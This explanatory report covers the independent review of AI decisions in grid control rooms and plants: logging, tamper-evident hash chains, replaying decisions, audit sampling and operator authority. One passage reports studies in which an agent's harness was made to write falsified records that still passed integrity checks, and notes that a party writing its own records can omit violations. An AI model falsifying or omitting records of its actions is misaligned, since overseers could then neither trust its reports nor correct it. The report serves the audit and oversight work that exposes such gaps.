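# Independent Review of AI Decisions in Power Grids and Industrial Plants

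## Where AI is used in control rooms and plants, and who answers for it

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as breakers and transformers on a power grid, valves and turbines in a plant, or robots on a factory line. Unlike a wrong entry in an accounting system, a wrong command in OT can black out a town or injure someone standing next to a machine. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. The guidance uses a broad definition of OT from the US standards institute NIST, which covers any programmable device that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do, including building management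 and fire control systems.

Engineers have used statistical models in this equipment for many years. Companies have recently begun adding machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Some companies are now trying language models and AI agents. The law and the operating rules still hold people and companies responsible for what the equipment does.

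### One reading, from sensor to operator

A large transformer at a substation is an oil-filled machine that changes the voltage of the power passing through it. A thermometer in the oil sends readings to a small industrial computer nearby, called a remote terminal unit. (In a factory, a programmable logic controller usually does this job.) Engineers have programmed this local controller to turn on the cooling fans above a certain temperature, so the fans start without anyone having to approve it.

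The controller also passes the reading up to a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, which gathers data from many sites and displays it on screens in a control room. If the oil keeps heating with every fan running, an alarm appears. The operator on shift can then move load to another transformer, send a crew, or wait ten minutes and look again. If she decides to switch, her command travels back down the same path until a motor opens a breaker. A database called a historian stores the temperature reading, and months later a maintenance planner may use it to decide when the transformer needs work.

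Engineers often describe this arrangement with the Purdue Model, which sorts the equipment into numbered levels. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI can be used, and they list established and potential uses together.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts, such as the thermometer and the fan motor | Data for training models |
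| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and office data |

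Predictive models dominate at the levels close to the equipment, while language models are mostly used in business networks, where they may work on data exported from OT. One reason is that an AI system may be too slow for a control process with strict deadlines. Another is that language models can fabricate answers. In December 2025 the agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

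### What the AI does today

A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, chose five uses of AI in grid control rooms for their maturity and the industry's interest in them. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* (Marot, Bessa and colleagues) lists them as renewable energy forecasting, security assessment (checking whether the grid would stay stable after a fault), alarm management, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management (relieving overloaded lines). Its survey of 109 people in 26 countries dates from late 2022 and early 2023, so it is better evidence of what engineers wanted then than of what is in use now.

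ERCOT, the system operator for about 90% of the electric load in Texas, balances supply and demand and keeps power flows within safe limits. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold and the other how much power large flexible customers will draw, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly steps for the next day and week. The tool averages forecasts from seven models and uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

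ERCOT is also building a tool to catch errors in market prices. Its staff still look for these errors with hand-written rules, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT lists real-time advice to operators, including when to cut off customers in an emergency, only as a potential use.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, describes the California system operator's pilot of an assistant called OATI Genie. Operators there have traditionally sifted through free-text outage reports by hand, often under time pressure, to work out how each outage affects the grid. The assistant picks out the relevant terms, matches them with SCADA, map and weather data, and gives the operator an account in ordinary language. Stewart and colleagues also report that the utility Southern California Edison has given its telecoms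 network engineers a chatbot that draws on the company's manuals. They warn that a wrong technical answer there could have serious consequences.

Maintenance is a natural first use of AI in plants, because a model can monitor a machine for months before anyone has to act on the result. According to ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs*, machine learning at the Indian utility Tata Power alerts engineers to trouble weeks or months before equipment fails. The article draws on a software vendor's conference and gives no count of false or missed alerts, so it is some evidence that Tata Power uses the tool but very little evidence that the tool works well.

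In their guidance, CISA and its partners give a fictional example of a model that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they name for it is replacing equipment too early, but a missed alert, where a generator fails without warning, is surely the more serious error.

In a second plant use, AI automatically adjusts heating and cooling systems in commercial and industrial buildings, without an engineer. The policy institute RAND modelled this kind of control over one bitterly cold week in Europe. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that, in the model, it more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

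It is hard to tell how common these uses of AI are. The trade magazine POWER reported an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewables. Of those, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but an executive can easily say that whatever the company is doing. The more useful figure is the 42% who put their companies in the exploratory or early stages.

### Advice and action

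In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action, and a person must act before anything changes. In closed-loop mode, the AI controls the equipment without a person approving each action. With the hot transformer, an advisory system might suggest moving load to its neighbour, and the operator would decide whether to do it. A closed-loop system would move the load itself, and the operator would see the change on her screen afterwards.

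The Californian assistant and Tata Power's alerts are advisory, while the automatic heating control is closed-loop. Many systems are harder to classify, including the best-known grid example, at the utility Entergy Louisiana. Stewart and colleagues present it as a success for closed-loop AI. The system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of outage by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. But they also describe the company replacing weak transformers in advance and sending out crews, which people have to agree to do. A reviewer would have to establish whether each action was advisory or closed-loop, since one product can work in both modes.

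Forecasts do not fit neatly into either definition. ERCOT's battery forecast does not recommend actions or switch equipment, but if it is wrong, an operator may hold back too little reserve as a result. The operator has then made the decision using information from a model, and it is harder to say whether that decision is really the operator's than the definitions of the two modes suggest.

CISA and its partners make a similar distinction between "passive" and "active" AI, and they are wary of active AI because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise companies to limit AI control that has no human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the equipment falls back to conventional automation. For passive systems, they give the milder advice to put the AI's recommendations through the company's existing process for approving changes.

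More closed-loop control is coming, but slowly. The German utility Stadtwerk am See and several research institutes built prototype AI controllers for local low-voltage grids to flatten peaks and, if necessary, curtail generation. They tested grid control in simulation, using data from an industrial estate. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* calls the state of the field "baby steps". In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced research funding for a project to bring AI agents into local distribution grids. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists it as a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine".

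### Automation that engineers can read

Machines have long acted on the grid without human approval. A protection relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker when the current passes a set limit, typically in a fraction of a second, which is faster than any operator could act. Plants have similar safety systems, such as those that shut down a process when pressure gets too high. So the lack of human approval cannot by itself be the objection to AI.

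A reviewer can check the relay's decision afterwards because an engineer chose its limit and wrote it down. Anyone competent can compare the recorded current with the setting and work out whether the relay should have opened the breaker. A learned model has no such setting to look up. Its behaviour comes from its training data, and it can become less accurate as the plant or grid changes, a problem engineers call drift. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same input can produce different answers. RAND's researchers warn that when AI makes a harmful decision, there might be no way to understand its reasoning or fix the problem.

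Designers can combine the two kinds of automation. In one arrangement that Stewart and colleagues describe, a neural network proposes a control action and a conventional physics-based calculation checks it before it takes effect, so the last step is still a rule that people can read. The opposite arrangement, in which a learned model adjusts the settings of the protection equipment, is more worrying. The relay still follows a simple limit, but no engineer chose the limit in force when a fault occurs. Stewart and colleagues put this sort of autonomous control in their highest category of consequence, because corrupted measurements could lead it to split the grid when nothing was wrong.

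### Who answers for what

At least seven parties have some responsibility for what happens to the transformer. The details vary by country and contract, but the usual division is roughly this:

- The equipment maker answers for the relay, controller or turbine as sold, including any AI built into it.
- The AI supplier answers for the model, for the testing behind it, and for warning customers about faults that come to light later.
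- The plant or grid company answers for the choice to install the AI, for its upkeep, for staff training and for the safety of the site.
- The operator on shift answers for what she did, or failed to do, with the information and authority she had.
- The system operator answers for the balance and stability of the grid as a whole.
- The regulator answers for the rules and for enforcing them.
- The accident investigator answers for an accurate account of what happened and why, once something has gone badly wrong.

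(The word "operator" causes trouble here. On shift it means a person, in "system operator" it means an organisation, and in CISA's phrase "owners and operators" it means the companies that run the infrastructure.)

Stewart and colleagues note that when an AI-enabled device causes a grid event, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable. Each could blame the others, and there may be more candidates, because a finished tool can combine one firm's model with another's integration work. CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. That rules out blaming the software but doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

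They recommend that companies use contracts to require vendors to disclose where a product uses AI, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the company switch it off. This is sensible advice for a large utility, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change anything, as Stewart and colleagues point out. Smaller utilities are also the most likely to buy a finished product instead of building their own.

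RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that overall performance began to decline as more of the grid operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of moves, and those without it struggled to understand these moves and respond. These are only simulations, but if real grids behave the same way, the system operator could also face problems caused by how companies interact, even when each company's own record looks reasonable.

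All of this assumes a usable record exists. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes one expert who thinks most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Nobody has counted how many utilities this is true of, but CISA and its partners also warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulation requires one.

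Somebody has to read the records of what the AI and the human did, on ordinary days as well as after failures. It is not obvious who that should be, because the people closest to the records are also the people whose decisions are in question. Suppose a model rated the hot transformer as safe to run for another day, the operator accepted that, and the transformer failed overnight. The operator knows what was on her screen, but her job may depend on what the review finds. The company's engineers hold the data, but they also chose the model. The supplier understands the model best, but would much rather find that the thermometer was at fault. A regulator or accident investigator is less involved, but may arrive only after serious damage, which most of the AI's recommendations will never cause.

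## What a decision log must contain and how a reviewer reads it

A control room already produces plenty of logs. The SCADA system records alarms and commands, the historian stores measurements, operators write notes in a shift logbook, and the server that runs an AI model usually keeps a debugging log. Someone investigating the hot transformer would want all four. But she might find that the server overwrites its log every week, that two clocks disagree by several seconds, or that any administrator can edit an entry without the change being recorded.

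A decision log is a single time-stamped record of what the AI received, what it recommended or did, and what people did in response. A raw log becomes an audit record, which can serve as evidence, once the company keeps it under rules set in advance. These rules cover which events the software must log, how to detect changes to the log, how long to keep entries (the law sometimes sets this) and who may read them.

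### One entry, written out

This example is invented, including the names and numbers. On a windy afternoon, a line with a limit of 1,000 MW is carrying 1,040 MW, or 104% of its limit. The line can tolerate this overload for about 15 minutes. An AI in advisory mode recommends cutting the output of Northmoor wind farm by 200 MW, and the operator accepts after 11 seconds. About 60% of any change in Northmoor's output flows through this line, so the cut should reduce the line's load by 0.6 × 200 = 120 MW, to 920 MW, or 92% of its limit.

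| Field | Entry 48,213 |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:32:07 |
| Inputs | Line 7 at 1,040 MW, limit 1,000 MW, 15 minutes allowed; Northmoor at 620 MW; network snapshot 9,114; one wind-speed reading four minutes old |
| AI identity and model version | ADV-02, no power to send commands; congestion adviser 3.2.1, settings file 44 |
| Output and confidence | Cut Northmoor by 200 MW; line expected at 92%; 0.91 probability that it stays below 100% for 30 minutes |
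| Alternatives shown | Cut Northmoor by 100 MW; line expected at 98% |
| Alternatives calculated but not shown | Switch at Eastgate substation; line expected at 96%, no wind power lost |
| Person and authority | Operator 0417; may cut up to 300 MW without a supervisor |
| Response | Accepted at 14:32:18, after 11 seconds; no reason given |
| Action taken | Command for a 200 MW cut at 14:32:19; confirmation from Northmoor at 14:32:21 |
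| Outcome | Northmoor down 200 MW by 14:36; line at 93% at 14:40; cut lifted at 15:26 |

### What each field is for

A reviewer needs the inputs to tell whether a mistake came from the model or its data. If a faulty meter reported 104% when the true figure was 94%, the cut was needless, but the model responded correctly to the reading it received. The log needs the values as the model received them, because a data historian may compress or correct readings afterwards. It also needs their age, which is why the log notes the age of the wind-speed reading.

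If a log entry omits the model version, nobody can tell whether the company had tested and approved the software that gave the advice. If the supplier later announces that version 3.2.1 overestimates how much power a wind farm adds to a line, the company will want to find every decision that relied on that version, which it can do only if every entry records the version. Each entry should also include the settings file, because an engineer can change the model's advice by editing the settings alone.

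The log must record the output as the operator saw it, so that a reviewer can tell whether the operator followed the advice. A single confidence figure tells the reviewer little, but hundreds of entries can show whether the figures are accurate. Of the recommendations given a confidence of about 0.9, roughly nine in ten should have worked. If only seven in ten did, operators have been relying on figures that were too high.

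The alternatives the operator could see partly determine whether she had a real choice. She was shown two cuts. The software had also calculated that switching at Eastgate would solve the problem without losing any wind power, but it did not display that option. Any criticism should go to whoever designed the display, but a reviewer with no record of the alternatives would probably blame the operator for wasting the wind power.

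A log of recommendations also omits the times when the AI recommended nothing. Eric Swidey, whose company offers AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, gives an example from cybersecurity in an opinion piece for the trade outlet Utility Dive. A monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts, and the utility can't explain what happened to the other 9,500. The same could happen on Line 7 if the adviser made no recommendation while the loading climbed to 110%. The software should therefore log every run of the model, including those that produce no advice.

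The log must identify the person who made the decision. Operators may share a login at a console, so an entry that reads "console 3" could refer to anyone in the room. The log must also record the authority she had at the time, so that a reviewer can tell whether she was allowed to make the decision even if the company has changed the 300 MW limit since.

The response time helps a reviewer judge whether she could have checked anything. Eleven seconds is short when the line allows 15 minutes, and it may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. But she may also have been watching Line 7 for ten minutes and already decided on a cut. Without the recorded time, a reviewer wouldn't know to ask her. The clock should start when the advice appears on her screen, which can be some time after the model produces it.

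The log needs a separate field for the action because the equipment may not do what the operator chose. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an approval should cover the exact details of an action, such as the recipient and attachment of an email. A control room log should therefore record that the operator approved 200 MW at Northmoor, not just that she pressed "accept". If the console then sent a command for 250 MW, a reviewer could see the mismatch.

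Reviewers need the outcome to work out how often the AI is right, but a good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good. Line 7 fell to 93%, close to the forecast, but perhaps the wind dropped at 14:35 and the line would have recovered by itself.

### What nine national agencies ask companies to log

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies covers roughly the first half of the Northmoor entry. The agencies ask companies to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and of the components that rely on them. For a maintenance model, they describe an audit trail of all the system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. They want companies to be able to track AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis.

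They also advise giving the AI an identity in the log that is distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. In the example, that identity is ADV-02. This is easy to do and important, because if the adviser used the operator's account, nobody could later tell its actions from hers.

The agencies give little advice on recording the operator's part in a decision. They want operators involved in critical decisions, but they don't ask companies to log which alternatives an operator saw, what authority she had or how long she took. A company could follow all of the logging advice and still be unable to show that a person made the decision.

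The agencies encourage companies to explore tools that make a model's decisions easier to understand, but call it "an open question" whether these techniques would be adequate for OT. A log should therefore not depend on an explanation field. A reviewer can test the inputs, the version and the output, which makes them much stronger evidence than plausible reasons generated by the software.

The voluntary guidance recommends reviewing the log through regular audits and compliance testing, and in sessions with vendors, governance boards and operators. It does not name an outside auditor, and for security audits a company may rely on proof that the vendor has carried them out.

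More detailed standards are coming. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard with common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The German engineering association VDE describes EN 18229-1, a related European draft intended to support the EU AI Act. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as a new user. According to Zhao, both standards were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

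### Detecting changes to the log

Suppose the cut at Northmoor caused trouble, and someone with access to the database would like the 11 seconds to be 41. A hash chain makes this harder. A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

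h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

Suppose entry 48,213 has the fingerprint 7b2e (real ones are much longer). If someone changes 11 to 41, anyone who recalculates the fingerprint gets e90c, which doesn't match the stored value. The forger could replace the stored value too, but the fingerprint of entry 48,214 was calculated partly from 7b2e, so it would no longer match when recalculated. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 48,213 to the end of the log.

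*AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a logging tool of this type, acknowledges that someone who controls the storage can rewrite the chain. The usual defence is to send the latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals, so that a rewritten chain would not match the outsider's copy. This doesn't require a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes keeping a signed log within the organisation and periodically lodging a fingerprint outside it. A system operator could send a fingerprint to its regulator every hour at almost no cost, and the regulator would learn nothing about the grid from it.

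The outside copy also helps with deletions from the end of the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy tool for screen-sharing assistants, notes that its hash chain detects changed or reordered entries but not entries missing from the end. If someone deleted everything after entry 48,212, the remaining chain would still be valid.

None of this guarantees that an entry is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents, where the program that runs the agent also writes the record. They added a hash chain to one such program and made it write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in the other 14. The chain passed every check in every run.

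A chain also does not make a log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, lists completeness as a non-goal. Dai and colleagues found incomplete logs in ordinary use too. One popular program, run unmodified, saved records that lacked some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and showed each record to three human readers. By majority vote, the readers noticed 37% of the altered records. Two AI readers noticed 49%. A third noticed 85%, but it also wrongly suspected 42% of the untouched records. Comparing the log with a second one, which the researchers kept outside the program, worked far better. In one set of runs, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

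Zhao proves that if the party under review writes all the records, no method of checking them can confirm that every action followed the rules. That party can leave out a violation, and the records will look the same as if it had never happened.

A decision log is easier to check in a power grid than in office software, because actions on equipment leave traces in other people's systems. Northmoor's controller received the command and its meter measured the drop. If a separate company owns the wind farm, the system operator can't easily edit either record. A reviewer should check that every cut in the decision log appears in Northmoor's data. They should also check that every cut at Northmoor has a log entry, since a missing entry is the more worrying of the two discrepancies.

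But outside records cover only physical effects. Nobody at Northmoor knows which alternatives were on the operator's screen or when they appeared. A reviewer therefore has only the company's word for the 11 seconds, unless a separate system records the screens.

### Running the decision again

Replay means recreating a past decision in a simulator. An engineer loads network snapshot 9,114, restores the other inputs and runs version 3.2.1 of the software with settings file 44. If the software again recommends cutting 200 MW, the log entry is probably an accurate account of what it did. She can then check whether the cut was necessary by simulating what would have happened if nobody had acted, and if the operator had switched at Eastgate instead.

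The engineer needs the old model to find out why the AI gave its advice. She can check whether the advice was good without that model, using a conventional simulator and the old state of the grid. She can't run the first test if only a retrained model is available, and she can't run either test without the grid data. The snapshot shows which breakers were closed, for example, and the 60% figure depends on that. If the true share was 30%, a 200 MW cut would have taken only 60 MW off the line and left it at 98%.

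Running the old inputs through the current model shows a reviewer what the company would do today, but not what the operator saw on 12 November. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes software for controlling business AI agents, separates this from reconstructing a decision under the version and rules in force at the time, because the two answer different audit questions.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) compares two versions of a simple credit-scoring model, an old one trained on 5,808 loan records and a new one trained on 7,745, with the same code and thresholds. The model has no randomness, so the same version always gives the same answer for the same applicant. When tested on 1,937 other applicants, the two versions had almost the same overall accuracy but gave different decisions for 23 people. For one of them, the old version gave a risk score of 0.558 and refused the loan.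 The new version gave 0.549, just under the cutoff of 0.55, and referred the case for review. Running the preserved old version reproduced the original refusal exactly.

Even a disagreement rate of 1.2% can matter, because all 23 applicants had scores very close to a cutoff. Disagreements on the grid would probably also occur mostly in close cases. A retrained model will still recommend a large cut for a line at 130%. Its advice is most likely to change in marginal cases, which are also the ones people argue about afterwards.

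Models that a supplier hosts on its own servers are harder to replay, because the customer can't keep a copy. The same study ran 32 invented financial cases through four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release reproduced all the original decisions, but the later releases reproduced only about 91%. Anthropic had also withdrawn a setting that reduces randomness. A utility that expects to be held accountable for an AI's advice has good reason to prefer a model it can store.

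A decision log must contain more than the model file, because an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, configurations and policies (Dvorackova, 2026, *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the software and hardware environment to the list. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical output when a decision is replayed (ibid.). If something is missing, the replay tool should stop, because substituting a similar model without telling the reviewer could clear the wrong party. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool whose exact mode does not run in that case.

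Swidey goes further, concluding that traditional auditing after the fact cannot keep up with AI. By the time an auditor reviews a decision, the company may have retrained the model three times, leaving the decision "orphaned" from its context. Swidey is writing about tools that sort security alerts and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the problem arises wherever companies discard old models.

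This is mainly a reason to keep the old versions of a model, though. A company that retrains a model three times can archive all three resulting versions. A model that updates itself continuously is harder to archive, since someone has to decide how often to save a copy. Most of Swidey's own remedies, such as records made at the time of the decision and logs that nobody can alter, help make a later audit work. The exception is a separate system that challenges each AI decision before it takes effect. That system could prevent some mistakes, but someone would still have to check afterwards how well it worked.

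There is little evidence on how many utilities could replay a decision today. Swidey believes most could not reconstruct why an AI tool dismissed an alert, but neither Swidey nor the expert Wilden quotes gives a count. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities, which suggests that the companies have noticed the problem. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who examined sixteen frameworks for building AI agents and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software. But these are general-purpose frameworks, not grid products. A regulator could learn more by choosing ten AI-assisted decisions from last year and asking each utility to replay them.

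### Which entries to read

Software can do some checks without a human reader, such as searching the whole log for entries with missing fields, operators who exceeded their authority, or commands that differ from what the operator approved. The company only has to state its claim precisely enough for software to check. "Our operators approve every cut" is too vague. Following Zhao's method, the company would say that in November an operator with the necessary authority approved each cut above 50 MW, for that amount, before the command went out. It would also name the records that could show whether the claim is true and who writes them.

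Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A single cut with no approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval records are complete. If the company has lost the records for the hour of the cut, the verdict is undecidable, because the approval may have existed. The reviewer should then report the loss as a separate failing.

Whether a recommendation was wrong is a matter of judgement, and people can't read everything. An adviser that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 entries a year. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, about 105 wrong decisions are somewhere in the log. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US food-safety inspectorate, gives the formula for finding at least one of them in a random sample:

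p = 1 − (1 − v)^n

Suppose one log entry in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer reads 300 entries. The chance that all 300 are fine is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so she has only about a 26% chance of finding a wrong decision. For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 3,000 entries, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. This assumes that she recognises every wrong decision she reads. If she recognises only half of them, she would need to read about 6,000 entries.

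A log can contain many wrong decisions even if a reviewer finds none in a sample. According to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an accountancy guide, an auditor who reads 300 entries and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.0%, with a 5% risk of being wrong. This log could therefore still contain up to about 1,000 wrong decisions.

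Grid auditors have often worked with smaller samples. The *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) from NERC, the body that oversees reliability standards for the North American grid, used a sample of 33 as an example. Thirty-three random entries would have about a 3% chance of including one of the wrong decisions. But the handbook was for checking things like equipment tests, which a company with poor habits will fail often. It is no longer current, since NERC's *ERO Enterprise Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020) has its own sampling guide. The handbook's advice to check that the source list is complete before drawing a sample is still sound.

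A reviewer can find mistakes more efficiently by choosing some entries deliberately. She might select every recommendation to cut more than 100 MW, because mistakes there do the most harm. She might also include every override, since the operator who rejected the advice has already given a second opinion on it. Near misses also belong in the group, such as a line that reached its limit after the AI had forecast a safe level. If the group has 1,200 entries and 1 in 50 is wrong, a random sample of 150 would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, with a twentieth of the reading.

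The reviewer also needs a statistical sample of the whole log. If she reads only large cuts, overrides and near misses, she can find serious mistakes but can't tell how often the AI is wrong. She would miss wrong recommendations that the operator accepted and that had a small effect and no visible harm, and there may be many of them. NERC's 2015 handbook lets auditors choose items by judgement, but it allows conclusions about the whole population only from statistical samples.

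## When a decision really belongs to the human operator

A cut is not necessarily the operator's decision just because the decision log shows that she pressed "accept" 11 seconds after the AI recommended it. If her instructions forbade her to refuse, or if everything she knew about the problem came from the AI, she did little more than press the button.

A decision is human-authoritative if it takes effect only when a named person chooses it, and that person has the authority, information, time and means to choose otherwise. If any of these four is missing, the decision belongs at least partly to someone else, such as the engineer who configured the software or the manager who wrote the instructions.

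### The four conditions

The operator must be able to reject the AI's advice without asking anyone, and her employer must not punish a reasonable refusal that turns out badly. A reviewer also has to distinguish between the several layers of authority over a grid. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the United States, organisations called reliability coordinators have the ultimate authority over reliability and stability. If a coordinator orders a local operator to cut a wind farm's output, the decision is the coordinator's, even though the operator carries it out.

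She also needs information that doesn't come only from the AI, such as a meter reading, a phone call to the substation or a conventional simulation. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, used a replica of a grid control room with a second console in "study mode", where an operator could explore a solution on an ordinary grid simulator before carrying it out. This is a much better check than an explanation from the AI that gave the advice, but it is still imperfect because the simulator and the AI may rely on the same faulty meter.

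An operator has enough time if she can notice the advice, check it, choose and act before the deadline. The operations manual in that experiment allows 15 minutes to deal with a risk of dangerously low voltage, and 30 minutes if the voltage could go dangerously high. If a check takes four minutes and the remedy takes ten, an operator with 15 minutes has one minute to spare. If the advice arrives two minutes late, she has to skip part of the check.

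Finally, the operator needs a workable alternative to the AI's recommendation. When a line is overloaded, doing nothing isn't workable, so an operator who can only "accept" or "reject" may have just one choice. Manual control is an alternative only if the equipment still supports it and she still knows how to use it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar requirements for human oversight in general. The people overseeing an AI must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to intervene, and a feasible intervention must exist. The paper counts the AI's own confidence estimates and explanations as useful information. They are useful, but an operator who has nothing else can check only whether the AI's decision is consistent with them.

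### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Companies usually describe human involvement with phrases such as "human in the loop". *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. The table adds mere sign-off to these four because it is common enough to need a name.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Use that Sharma and Pursiainen suggest | Is the action human-authoritative? |
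|---|---|---|---|
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds | No |
| Human-on-the-loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Only when she steps in and the four conditions hold |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves an action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage | Only if the four conditions hold |
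| Human-in-command | Sets goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds | Crises and disaster recovery | The limits can be; the AI's actions within them are not |
| Mere sign-off | Approves without a real chance to refuse | None | No |

Sharma and Pursiainen consider the difference between "in" and "on" the loop crucial. A person on the loop can override the machine, whereas a person in the loop has to approve the action before the machine can proceed. A reviewer can use this distinction to determine whether the machine waited, but not whether the person could do anything useful in the meantime. A supervisor who approves 60 maintenance recommendations with one click at the end of a shift is formally in the loop, and her sign-off looks the same on a flow chart as a careful decision.

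Under human-in-command, a person may set the AI's limits without deciding each action it takes within them. Suppose a manager decides, after weeks of study, that the AI may cut any wind farm's output by up to 100 MW on its own. That limit is a human-authoritative decision. If the AI later cuts 80 MW, no person has decided on that cut, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the operator on shift. A reviewer who thinks the cut was foolish should examine the limit and the manager's reasons for it.

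Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that a company use several modes at once and switch between them, so a reviewer needs to know which mode applied when a decision was made. They drew the modes from existing research, standards and the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight but doesn't rule out full automation. They didn't test how well people catch mistakes in each mode.

### Hard cases

Suppose the AI's advice takes effect unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds. The action then goes ahead even if she is on the phone, though the company may say that she has the final word. The log looks the same whether she agreed or never saw the message. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several volunteers in a chemical-plant simulator didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions.

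This arrangement is human-on-the-loop, and a reviewer should count it as closed-loop mode. A five-minute veto period would make the veto more useful, but it wouldn't make the action human-authoritative, because the system would still act without the operator's approval. Acting by default may still be the better design where a delay is more dangerous than an occasional mistake, but whoever chose the default should have to justify it.

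A second difficulty arises when the operator sees only the options the AI selected. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch-German system operator TenneT, recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines up to a day ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes how the tool gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to stop them from relying on the AI too much or too little. It is a clear improvement, but a list of five plans can still omit the best one, as the display in the Northmoor example omitted the switch at Eastgate.

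A decision still belongs to the operator if she could have found another plan and carried it out in time. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a way to make this easier. In its design for an unexpected outage, the operator tells the AI which region to concentrate on and asks for new results within five minutes. When planning further ahead, she can fix the layout of one substation and have the AI work around it. The AI can then use her ideas, whereas GridOptions currently passes information only from the AI to the operator. A reviewer could count how often operators carry out a plan that wasn't on the AI's original list, though a count of zero over a year could mean either that the lists are excellent or that operators aren't looking beyond them.

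Some companies may require operators to justify refusals but not acceptances, which gives operators a reason to accept. If each refusal takes two minutes to write up and an operator receives 40 recommendations in a shift, refusing a quarter of them adds 20 minutes of work, while accepting them all adds none. It still seems reasonable to ask why someone ignored an expensive system, and a reviewer will want the answer. Gaube and colleagues warn about a similar incentive when productivity targets reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

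When an operator must write an explanation only if she refuses the AI's advice, she still has the authority to refuse, but the extra work discourages her from using it. A fairer rule would require a short reason for every large action, whether she accepts or refuses it, and leave longer explanations until after the shift. If a company already has the one-sided rule, the reviewer should compare refusal rates before and after it began. A sharp fall with no improvement in the advice would suggest that operators are accepting some of it to avoid the paperwork.

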